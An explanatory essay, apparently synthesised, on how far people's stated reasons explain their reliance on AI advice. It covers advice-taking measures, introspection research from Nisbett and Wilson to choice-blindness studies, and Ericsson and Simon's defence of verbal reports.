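# How far people's stated reasons explain why they followed AI advice

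## What it means to explain why someone followed AI advice

People now make many decisions with advice from AI systems. For example, a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default. Researchers want to know why people follow this advice, partly because it is sometimes wrong. Many studies ask people for their reasons, since that is the easiest approach. It is harder to tell whether those reasons explain the decisions, and psychologists were debating that question long before anyone took advice from software.

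Suppose a nurse who plans staffing at a hospital has to estimate how many patients will come to the emergency department tomorrow. She writes down 40. A forecasting system then shows her its estimate of 60, with a one-line explanation that tomorrow is a public holiday and flu cases are rising. She changes her figure to 50. When a colleague asks why, she says, "Its explanation made sense."

### Cause, justification and description

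Her sentence could mean that the explanation caused her to move from 40 to 50, and that a worse one would have moved her less or not at all. It could be a justification, meaning that going up was sensible because holidays and flu do fill emergency departments. Or it could describe what she thought when she read the line, something like "yes, that makes sense".

A stated reason can justify a decision, describe the person's impression of the advice, or identify what caused the decision, and it can do some of these without the others. Suppose someone revises an estimate after reading an AI's explanation and says she did so because the explanation made sense. The explanation might be excellent, and she might have found it so, but she might have revised out of a habit of moving halfway toward any second opinion. Her statement would then be a fair justification and a true description of her impression,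 but wrong about the cause. Or the explanation might be nonsense that she skimmed and took to be sound. It would then not justify the revision, though her impression that it made sense may well have caused it.

Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts, and from explanatory reasons, which explain why they acted. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so her infidelity cannot be a normative reason for anything. Her supposed infidelity is Othello's motivating reason, and the fact that he believes in it is the explanatory reason.

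People think of considerations they do not act on, so a description of someone's thoughts includes more than their motivating reasons. Someone might vacuum the house early in the morning knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of these thoughts. That possibility was central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. An honest report would mention both thoughts, but even a complete list of what went through the person's mind would not show which one they acted on.

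Which reading matters depends on who is asking. A manager reviewing the nurse's staffing plan may care only whether she had good grounds for it. A designer deciding whether to keep the line of explanation on the screen needs to know whether it has any causal effect.

### Agreement, following and influence

"Followed the advice" is also a loose phrase, and can refer to agreement, reliance or influence. Agreement is a match between a person's judgement and the AI's, and it can exist before the person sees any advice. Following the advice means going along with it, wholly or in part, after seeing it, which researchers usually call reliance. Influence is the difference between what the person decided and what they would have decided without the advice or with different advice.

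People can agree with AI advice without being influenced by it. If a radiologist has already spotted a tumour when the software flags the same place on the scan, her report agrees with the advice, and in the everyday sense she follows it, but she would have reported the tumour with the software switched off. Asking her why the advice persuaded her wrongly presupposes that it did. Advice can also influence people who don't agree with it. The nurse's final answer of 50 differed from the AI's, but the AI still shifted her answer by ten patients. Someone who distrusts a system enough to revise away from its figure is influenced by it without following it at all.

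Common measures blur these distinctions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, counts participants as adhering to the AI whenever their verdict matches its overall advice, which measures agreement. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object to this kind of scoring because it cannot distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. They add that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone into an error or the person would have made the same error alone.

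Trust is different from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still conclude that taking the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular tip. So "I trust it" is at most a possible reason for relying on a system. Researchers do not always keep the terms separate. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats answers to a trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance".

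### Measuring how far advice moved someone

To measure the influence of advice, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it, so they usually ask for the decision twice. In what psychologists call a judge–advisor system, a "judge" makes a decision, receives advice from an "advisor", and decides again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial with an AI as the advisor. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes/no prediction about them, and rates their confidence in the prediction on a seven-point scale. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and has to pick out the features the AI highlighted, as a check that they have read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people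 rely on AI when they should, 20 of which used this kind of sequence.

The first answer is an imperfect stand-in for the decision a person would have made without advice. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, and in this design, that change looks like an effect of the AI's advice. Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to follow the AI than if they had seen its advice before answering, as they often do outside the laboratory.

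For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

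For the nurse this is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and can mislead when the two are close. If the AI had also said 40, the denominator would be zero. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, an experiment on advice-taking, dropped such trials. If the AI had said 41, raising the estimate by one patient would count as full adoption, and raising it by two would give a weight of 2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out rounds in which the estimate and advice differ by less than five units and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1.

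Researchers must decide how to handle scores outside that range. Someone who overshoots the advice scores above 1, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows common practice in setting such scores to 1. With the formula above, someone who moves away from the advice scores below 0. But some studies, including the sleep deprivation study, divide absolute differences, which removes the minus sign. A nurse who dropped from 40 to 30 in response to the AI's 60 would then score 0.5, the same as the nurse who moved halfway toward the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* also uses absolute differences, but avoids this problem by removing every case in which the final estimate falls outside the span between the first estimate and the advice.

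A person's average weight on advice can hide how they used it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe a hypothetical person who ignores advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, which looks like steady, cautious compromise even though the person never compromised. When the distance to the advice varies, averaging the weights and fitting a regression can also give quite different results. A person who moves ten units towards advice ten units away, and ten units towards advice a hundred units away, has weights of 1 and 0.1, and a mean of 0.55. A regression line fitted through zero to the same two trials has a slope of about 0.11, because the trial with the larger gap dominates the fit. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice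 taking and related phenomena*, argue that the ratio formulas, though simple, pose several measurement problems, and propose regression weights as an alternative.

Advice can also affect someone when its weight is zero. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, point out that advice close to a person's own estimate can serve as confirmation. If the AI's estimate had been 42, the nurse might have kept her 40 and felt surer of it, but the formula would not have measured that change.

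A person can't move partway toward the AI's answer on a yes/no choice, so researchers use a switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, initially disagrees with the AI on 20, and switches on 8 of those. Her switching rate is 8/20, or 0.4. If she keeps her answer wherever the two already matched, she ends up agreeing with the AI on 88 of the 100 applications, and a reader who saw only that figure would overestimate the AI's influence on her. Dividing the 8 switches by all 100 applications would give 0.08, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

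The calculation leaves out the other 80 applications. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) went further by showing participants advice only when it contradicted their first choice. The switching rate also misses changes in confidence. If an officer goes from nearly certain to barely persuaded but keeps her answer, the rate treats her as unaffected by the advice. Nor does the rate work for numerical estimates, for which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) names weight of advice as the only suitable measure among those it compares.

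### The forms a stated reason takes

A weight of 0.5 means that the nurse moved halfway toward the advice. It doesn't show whether she moved because of the explanation, the number alone, or the system's reputation on the ward. To find out why, researchers often rely on what participants say. They collect these statements in four main ways, which differ in when participants speak and what they have to answer.

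With a rating scale, the researcher supplies a possible reason and the participant rates how much it mattered. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* asks, "How much did the AI influence your decisions?", with answers from 1 to 5. This question addresses influence directly, but it is hard to answer well because participants need some idea of what they would have decided without the AI. They must also give a single number for a whole series of decisions, though the AI may have changed some and not others. The question doesn't cover what about the AI made the difference.

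A written answer lets the participant choose the reason. Researchers can ask for one after every decision, while memory is fresh, or once at the end, when the participant has to summarise dozens of decisions in a sentence. They can also word the question to ask for a cause ("Why did you change your estimate?") or a justification ("Please justify your estimate"), but a participant can easily answer the first question as though it were the second.

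Interviews usually come later still, after the task is over. The interviewer can ask follow-up questions, such as what the nurse meant by "made sense" or whether she would have gone up without the advice. But each question also gives her material for an answer she might never have given unprompted.

In a think-aloud study, participants voice their thoughts during the task, and the researcher doesn't ask them to explain those thoughts. The nurse might mutter, "Sixty... oh, the holiday, I forgot the holiday." She is describing her thoughts as they occur, which is the best time to describe them, but she isn't claiming that they made her change her estimate. Any conclusion about what caused the change is the researcher's inference.

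In open answers, people can describe uses of advice that a fixed scale leaves out. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, who saw an AI's sources of uncertainty alongside its advice, reported using them to "judge when to trust the system less". This is a fairly specific account of how they used a feature, but it may not be accurate.

### When a stated reason names a cause

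The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's influential view that a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it. On that view, the nurse's remark implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, whether or not she notices it. A stated reason names a cause correctly only if changing that cause would have changed the decision.

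Without advice she would presumably have stayed at 40, but this shows only that something about the advice mattered. Testing the explanation's effect means holding fixed her first estimate, the AI's 60 and everything else up to the moment the explanation appeared, then imagining a poor explanation, or none, in its place. If she would still have gone to 50, the explanation made no difference to her figure, however sensible it was. If she would have stopped at 45, it accounts for part of the move. Othello's case complicates this test, because she claims that the explanation made sense to her, and substituting a bad one tests that claim only if she would have noticed that it was bad.

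The test is known to miss some causes. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin's shot plainly caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because the second would have fired if the first had not. Advice can work the same way. If the explanation had not persuaded the nurse, perhaps she would have looked up the system's track record, and that would have moved her to 50 as well. In that case, the explanation did move her, but she would have reached 50 without it. Lewis dealt with the assassins by tracing a chain of intermediate events, each depending on the one before, from the first assassin's aim through the bullet's flight to the death. The nurse's chain would run through what she read and thought on her way to 50.

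Two sufficient causes can also operate together, with neither pre-empting the other, and Lewis considered such cases too unclear to test a theory on. Chance may also lead the same person to respond differently to the same advice on different occasions. Lewis allowed for chance with a looser test of whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause, and this is usually the sensible way to read a claim about a human decision. Failing the strict test therefore counts against a stated reason but does not always refute it.

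In practice, nobody can watch the nurse make the same decision both with and without the explanation. Researchers can vary the explanation at random across many people and compare the groups. The nurse can only judge for herself what influenced her, and she may be wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much that judgement is worth. One long-standing view in psychology is that people assemble such reasons afterwards from plausible theories, without access to the process that produced the decision. A rival view is that people can often report what moved them if they are asked the right question at the right time. Some researchers who study AI advice defend participants' accounts as a source of considerations that no experimenter would have thought to test. Others prefer changing the advice or recording what people look at to asking them for reasons.

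## The view that stated reasons are reconstructed afterwards

The view that people work out their reasons afterwards owes most to a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When people are asked why they did something, their answer may feel like a memory of the process, but it is closer to an educated guess that a bystander could also have made.

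They accepted that a person knows things about herself that nobody else does, including her sensations, plans and history, and what she was paying attention to. They claimed that she cannot observe the step from what she took in to what she decided. The nurse who raised her estimate from 40 patients to 50 would know that she read the line about the holiday and found it sensible, but she could not tell by looking inward that it had changed her estimate.

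### Noticing the cause, the response and the link

To report an influence correctly, a person has to be aware of whatever influenced them, aware of their own response, and able to connect the two. Nisbett and Wilson gathered evidence that people can fail at each of these.

As an example of people failing to notice the influence itself, they cite a 1975 experiment by the psychologist William Wilson. He played tones into one ear while participants followed a voice in the other. Participants later said they had heard nothing in the unattended ear. They could not tell the tones he had played from new ones, but they liked the old ones better.

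People can also fail to notice that their own opinion has changed. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools. One to two weeks later, they put the students into small discussion groups with a planted student, who argued against the view the others shared. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, those who had supported busing remembered having opposed it. None said that the discussion had changed their mind, and they could hardly explain a change they did not know about. Studies that ask for a decision before and after AI advice record the first answer, so the researcher can tell whether the decision changed, but a participant who explains her decisions at the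 end may not know that it did.

People who follow AI advice have usually seen both the advice and their own answer, so the failure that matters most here is not noticing the link between the two. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, some of them chosen to steer answers in a later task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the steering doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide." Because target answers were half as common without the steering, about half of the students who gave one after learning the relevant pair would have given it anyway, and for them a reason like the mother's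 detergent may have been correct.

People also credited things that had no detectable effect. In another of these studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly students rated the extract's impact on them, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. People given AI advice could likewise credit the AI's explanation with persuading them when they would have followed the recommendation just as often without it.

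The study in the review that most resembles AI advice is an unpublished one by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky. They asked 60 students to guess how people behaved on average in three experiments, after telling some of them how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. Those students' guesses moved strongly toward that participant's behavior for some experiments and not at all for others. The students said they had relied on the information moderately, and equally whether or not it had affected their guesses.

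Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to this evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. They conceded that people may have said an ineffective passage influenced them because they sensed that the experimenter expected that answer. They also accepted that such studies cannot show that people are never accurate. Testing that would require interrupting people mid-decision or coaching them to observe their own thinking, whereas these studies only asked questions seconds or minutes later.

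### Reasons as plausible guesses

People can usually give a reason when asked why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they find this reason by judging how plausible it is that a particular thing would cause a particular response, rather than by remembering what led them to act. Some of these judgements rest on explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed. Others rest on shared assumptions about what pleases or upsets people, or on patterns people believe they have noticed in themselves. If none of these helps, people look for a cause that resembles the effect.

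Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, come up with the obvious answer, and checked only that his worst enemies had not turned up.

Stated reasons can be true on this theory. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly say that this is why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates, but inaccurate when people do not think of the cause as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson's examples of such causes include the order and position of options, contrasts with the previous item, and many anchoring effects, in which a figure pulls later estimates toward it. They also expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was present and fill the gap with theory.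 If they are right, the end of a long study is a poor time to ask people for their reasons.

On this account, almost anyone in the nurse's place would say "Its explanation made sense." That would be true if the explanation had persuaded her, but she would say it just as readily if she had moved toward the AI's figure simply because it was the only other number on the screen. She would be least reliable about things like whether seeing the figure above the explanation affected her, which a designer might particularly want to know.

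Training can make people's stated reasons more accurate without giving them insight into their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson discussed studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave each piece of information, and researchers compared the answers with weights estimated from their judgements. The two differed seriously but usually showed at least some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were reciting rules from their training and could have given the same weights before seeing any cases. They therefore suggested asking people in advance how they will weigh the information, or how a typical colleague would, and treating later reports as self-knowledge only to the extent that they are more accurate than those predictions. Researchers on AI advice could easily do this by asking participants before the task what they expect to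 sway them.

### Stockings and strings

In the best-known study supporting this view, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. Position also affected choices in a study of 378 people judging four different nightgowns. The researchers had set out to vary how the garments smelled and found the position effect by accident.

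The stockings are the stronger evidence, because people expect knit, sheerness and weave to matter in stockings, and none of these could have favoured one identical pair over another. However, any single shopper would have struggled to see the effect, because the preference for the right-hand side shows up across 52 choices and each shopper made only one.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that sceptics expect people to introspect the causes of a mental process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. It adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper could accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison favoured the right-hand pair. This is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's own guess that shoppers had carried over the habit of looking around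 before settling, which would favour whatever they looked at last. A shopper might well have noticed herself holding off without thinking of it as a reason for her choice.

The objection may successfully defend introspection, but it does little to help researchers who use stated reasons to find causes, because an accurate description of the comparison doesn't identify a cause. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged a more mundane worry, that people denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look foolish.

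Their other famous example is Norman Maier's two-string problem, from 1931. Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked participants to tie the ends together. The room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and participants easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. After each solution, Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

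Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. When pressed, just under a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Before giving the real hint, Maier had given some participants a useless one, twirling a weight on a cord. All of these participants said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had not. A twirling weight looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so this is the mistake the plausibility theory predicts.

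Nisbett and Wilson noted that this is one type of problem, a spatial one, which people may find hard to put into words. It is still useful for thinking about AI advice, because an AI's suggestion can also prompt an idea that the person then believes is their own.

### Participants compared with observers

If people infer their reasons from shared theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should be able to predict the reasons they give. Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment in which Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a long application file for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. In some versions of the file, the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some of the women also expected to meet her. They all rated how much they liked the applicant and how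 sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then rated how each of the five factors had influenced each judgement.

Observers saw no file and answered general questions, such as how learning that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The experimenters measured the actual effect of each factor by comparing the ratings of readers who had encountered it with the ratings of those who had not. They calculated how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' predictions and the actual effects.

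| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their judgements of intelligence, but the observers were right too, with a correlation of .98 between their predictions and the actual effects. Everyone knows that good academic credentials make a person seem clever. On the other three judgements the readers' reports bore little relation to what had influenced them, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is not enough to show self-knowledge, and that it has to be more accurate than what an outsider could say. (Morris and colleagues have since made this comparison stricter by using matched observers,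 who see another person's actual choices.)

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller criticised both the statistics and the reasoning. They argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates had used inappropriate statistical tests, and their reanalysis of the data from Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that readers had access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table are indeed weak evidence. Each compares group averages for five factors, so a correlation of .14 or even −.31 is based on only five data points and is compatible with a wide range of true values. Averages also cannot show whether the readers most influenced by a factor reported the most influence.

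Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes as something participants could not observe. In this experiment, an effect is a difference between two groups, and each reader was in only one of them, just as the nurse made her decision only once. This seems to explain why the task is hard, but a report can be wrong even if the person had no way to check it.

The match between readers and observers is also weaker evidence for a lack of access than it looks, because a reader who remembered being impressed by the applicant's credentials would give the same answer as an observer who merely inferred it. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that using the match to show a lack of access confounds the test. They also thought the rest of the data might reflect demand characteristics, the cues participants use to work out what an experimenter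 expects. Critics have continued to argue over what a fair test of awareness would require, and Newell and Shanks later proposed criteria for one.

Observers with a one-line description were as accurate as the readers about what influenced judgments of intelligence. Nisbett and Bellows's result therefore shows that a stated reason can be correct without being evidence of insight, but not that the readers lacked insight.

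### Choice blindness

The comparison with observers eventually stopped making progress, partly because nobody could say what a genuine introspective report would look like. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) tried to get around this by collecting reasons people gave for choices they had not made, since those reasons could not be genuine.

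Johansson and colleagues introduced the method in a 2005 study of faces. The experimenter showed participants two photographs of women and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then presented the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On a few of those, the experimenter used a trick with a second card to present the rejected photograph instead. Johansson and colleagues call it choice blindness when a participant does not object and explains why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only in interviews afterwards. Raters who did not know which reasons were for swapped faces judged how emotional, specific and certain each reason was. They found no difference between reasons given for swapped faces and reasons given for actual choices.

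For the 2006 analysis, Johansson and colleagues used a new set of reports. Eighty people each made 15 choices between faces, with four seconds for each, and explained six of them. The experimenters had swapped the faces on three of those six. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing these and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 163 reasons for swapped faces and 228 for faces that people had chosen. Some participants gave their reasons without encouragement, using about 20 words on average. Others used an average of 97 words when the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked "what's more?"

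If people can consult their real reasons, they should say more about a real choice and hesitate less. Johansson and colleagues counted hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", along with pauses, laughter and many other features, and found almost no differences. In the longer reports, people explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the shorter reports or in the data from 2005. Johansson and colleagues made around fifty comparisons, so two or three would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

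This result does not show that people also invent the reasons for their real choices. In both cases the participant was looking at a face and may have simply said what was nice about it, which would sound much the same whether or not they remembered why they had made their choice. The result is more troubling for researchers and anyone else who has to judge stated reasons from the outside, because the detail and confidence of an explanation gave almost no indication of whether it was about the participant's real choice.

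### Swapped preferences between AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) extended this method to text written by AI. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses, the kind of judgement developers collect to train language models. On half of the trials, a second page then showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify their choice in writing. On four trials per person, it showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that described it as their selection. The page had no label or side-by-side view that could have revealed the swap.

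Participants said something was wrong on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Wu sorted the justifications by the text they matched. In 21% of swaps, the justification drew on the swapped text. For example, one participant had picked a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 34.5% of swaps, the justification matched the response the person had originally chosen. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match either, as in "Good response. I like it".

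The 91% undetected figure is therefore a poor measure of how often people made up reasons. They clearly did so in 42 of the 200 swaps, and in 69 they gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Wu interprets those 69 as implicit detection, in which people register the swap without being able to identify it. They may instead have barely looked at the second page and written down why they had made their original choice. If so, they missed the swap but still explained their actual decision, roughly as defenders of stated reasons would hope.

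The classification of trials is open to some doubt. Language models first sorted the trials, with manual checks, and a second round of review moved 13 of them to a different category. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the text was not the one they had selected, so complaints about its quality did not count. Participants' preferences may also have been weak to begin with, and people who barely prefer one text to another have little reason to object when the text is swapped. Their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

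This study tested which AI texts people preferred, not how they follow AI advice. The AI did not recommend anything to the participants, and they had no earlier judgement for it to change. A closer test would change the record of the nurse's final estimate from 50 to 58, then ask her why the AI had persuaded her to go so high. The results from faces and texts make it plausible that some people would explain an estimate they never gave, but they don't provide a good estimate of how many.

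### Why people keep quiet about a swap

Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Choice blindness experiments generally treat silence as a sign that a person noticed nothing, but these nine cases suggest that this is a mistake. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by adding a memory test and measuring participants' pupils, which widen when something surprises or arouses a person.

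In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, 41 people each made 30 choices between colour photographs on a computer. After eight of these choices, the screen showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet. They identified 115 of the 138 unreported swaps, and wrongly picked out fewer than one unaltered pair each on average. Ten people had reported no swaps during the task, but they later picked out an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants had thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault.

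Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when participants did not report the swap. The evidence is less clear for swaps that participants neither reported at the time nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues had only 16 such trials with usable data in their first experiment, and the widening was not statistically significant. It was significant in their second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much as in the original studies. But the faces were harder to remember, and participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Because they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported, failing the memory test with faces does not show that a person missed the swap.

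Across the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. That figure depends heavily on the colour photographs, which supplied 115 of the 135 cases. People who have just learned about a manipulation may also work out which pictures it affected and mistake this for having noticed at the time. The pupil data are less open to this error because they come from the moment of the swap, but a wider pupil does not show that a person knew what was wrong. Pärnamets and colleagues found similar widening in 2023 and suggested that it might reflect mental effort by people who were unaware of the swap.

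The new experiments also made swaps easier to catch than the original 2005 study did. Participants immediately objected to well over half of the swaps, compared with only 13% in 2005. Grassi and colleagues expect that people silently notice swaps in the card version too, but they did not test this. Their results still undermine the usual scoring, because a participant who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it.

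Whether people speak up probably also depends on what they think of the experimenter. *Social Cues for Experimenter Incompetence Influence Choice Blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found, as its title indicates, that signs of an incompetent experimenter affected the results. Wu cites this paper in suggesting that low detection fits an online setting where participants trust the platform. Distrust might make people check more carefully, or it might make them readier to complain about what they have already noticed, in which case these experiments partly measure politeness.

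This suggests that people's stated reasons can be wrong even when their introspection is accurate. Of the ten people who never objected in the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, eight said that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. They apparently knew that the choice was not theirs but explained it fluently anyway, because they thought the experiment required it. A participant in a study of AI advice could do the same when a researcher asks her why she found the advice convincing. She might know that she had settled on her answer before the advice appeared and still give a reason why it convinced her.

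## The view that people can often report what moved them

Psychologists who defend self-reports think people can often say how they reached a decision if researchers ask about thoughts they actually had, ask soon enough, and check the answers against a fair measure of how they decided. These psychologists accept that people cannot observe everything in their minds, but they often blame inaccurate answers on the questions. People who explain a choice they know they didn't make, for example, are going along with the question, and a different question might have got a truer answer.

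### Thoughts that people can speak aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, examined when people's reports of their own thinking should be accurate. They treated these reports as behaviour, much like reaction times or eye movements, which researchers can interpret only if they have a theory of what produced them. They proposed that people can report whatever they are attending to. This information is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items and soon loses them.

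Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head has to keep 315 (7 × 45) in mind to reach 765, so she can say "315" as she works. When she adds 3 and 4, she has no intermediate step to report because she remembers the answer. With enough practice, people stop attending to the steps of harder tasks too, so an expert may have less to report than a novice.

Ericsson and Simon argued that speaking a thought that is already in words should not change it. Putting an image into words takes longer but should leave the rest of the process much the same. Explaining a thought can change the decision, because people don't normally attend to their reasons for everything they do and may have to think more to work them out. If the nurse mutters "Sixty... oh, the holiday", she is only voicing what she would have thought anyway. But if a researcher makes her justify each change as she makes it, she may look for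 a good reason to go up, find only a weak one, and stay closer to 40.

The experiments they reviewed mostly fit this account. In a 1973 study by Karpf, people who thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters solved about as many problems as people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons had larger effects. Gagné and Smith (1962) had people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They found shorter solutions than silent participants and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found a similar improvement when people gave their reasons silently, so it apparently came from looking for reasons and not from talking. In another study, clinical psychologists judged two series of cases, and some had to explain their judgements during the second. Those who explained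 took two or three times as long, and their judgements were less consistent with their earlier ones than those of colleagues who stayed silent, probably because they had begun to weigh the information differently.

Delay makes reports less reliable because short-term memory can lose its contents within seconds once attention moves elsewhere. Some thoughts survive in long-term memory, but after thirty similar forecasts the nurse may recall a thought from a different day's forecast. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" adds to the problem because it asks for a summary, which she can give from common sense alone. Ericsson and Simon also warned against prompting. If a researcher asks whether the explanation persuaded her, she can say yes without remembering anything. Her mentioning the holiday unprompted is better evidence that she had thought of it.

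Ericsson and Simon used the same theory to answer Nisbett and Wilson, who had allowed that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking. That covers most of what Ericsson and Simon wanted to rely on. They argued that the failures came largely from asking people about things that were never in their memory. For example, someone who read one version of a story has no memory of how she would have reacted to another. They also pointed to a neglected detail in Maier's two-cord study, where everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the swinging cord. The people who left it out said the idea had come all at once.

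This defence limits what people's reports can show. To answer "Did the explanation change your estimate?", the nurse would need to know what she would have estimated without it, and by Ericsson and Simon's own account she has no memory of that. If her report never mentions the explanation, that is also only weak evidence that it had no effect. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

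### Whether thinking aloud changes the decision

Reports made during a task avoid most of the problems of delay, but they are of little use if talking changes the decision. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on performance, whereas describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down.

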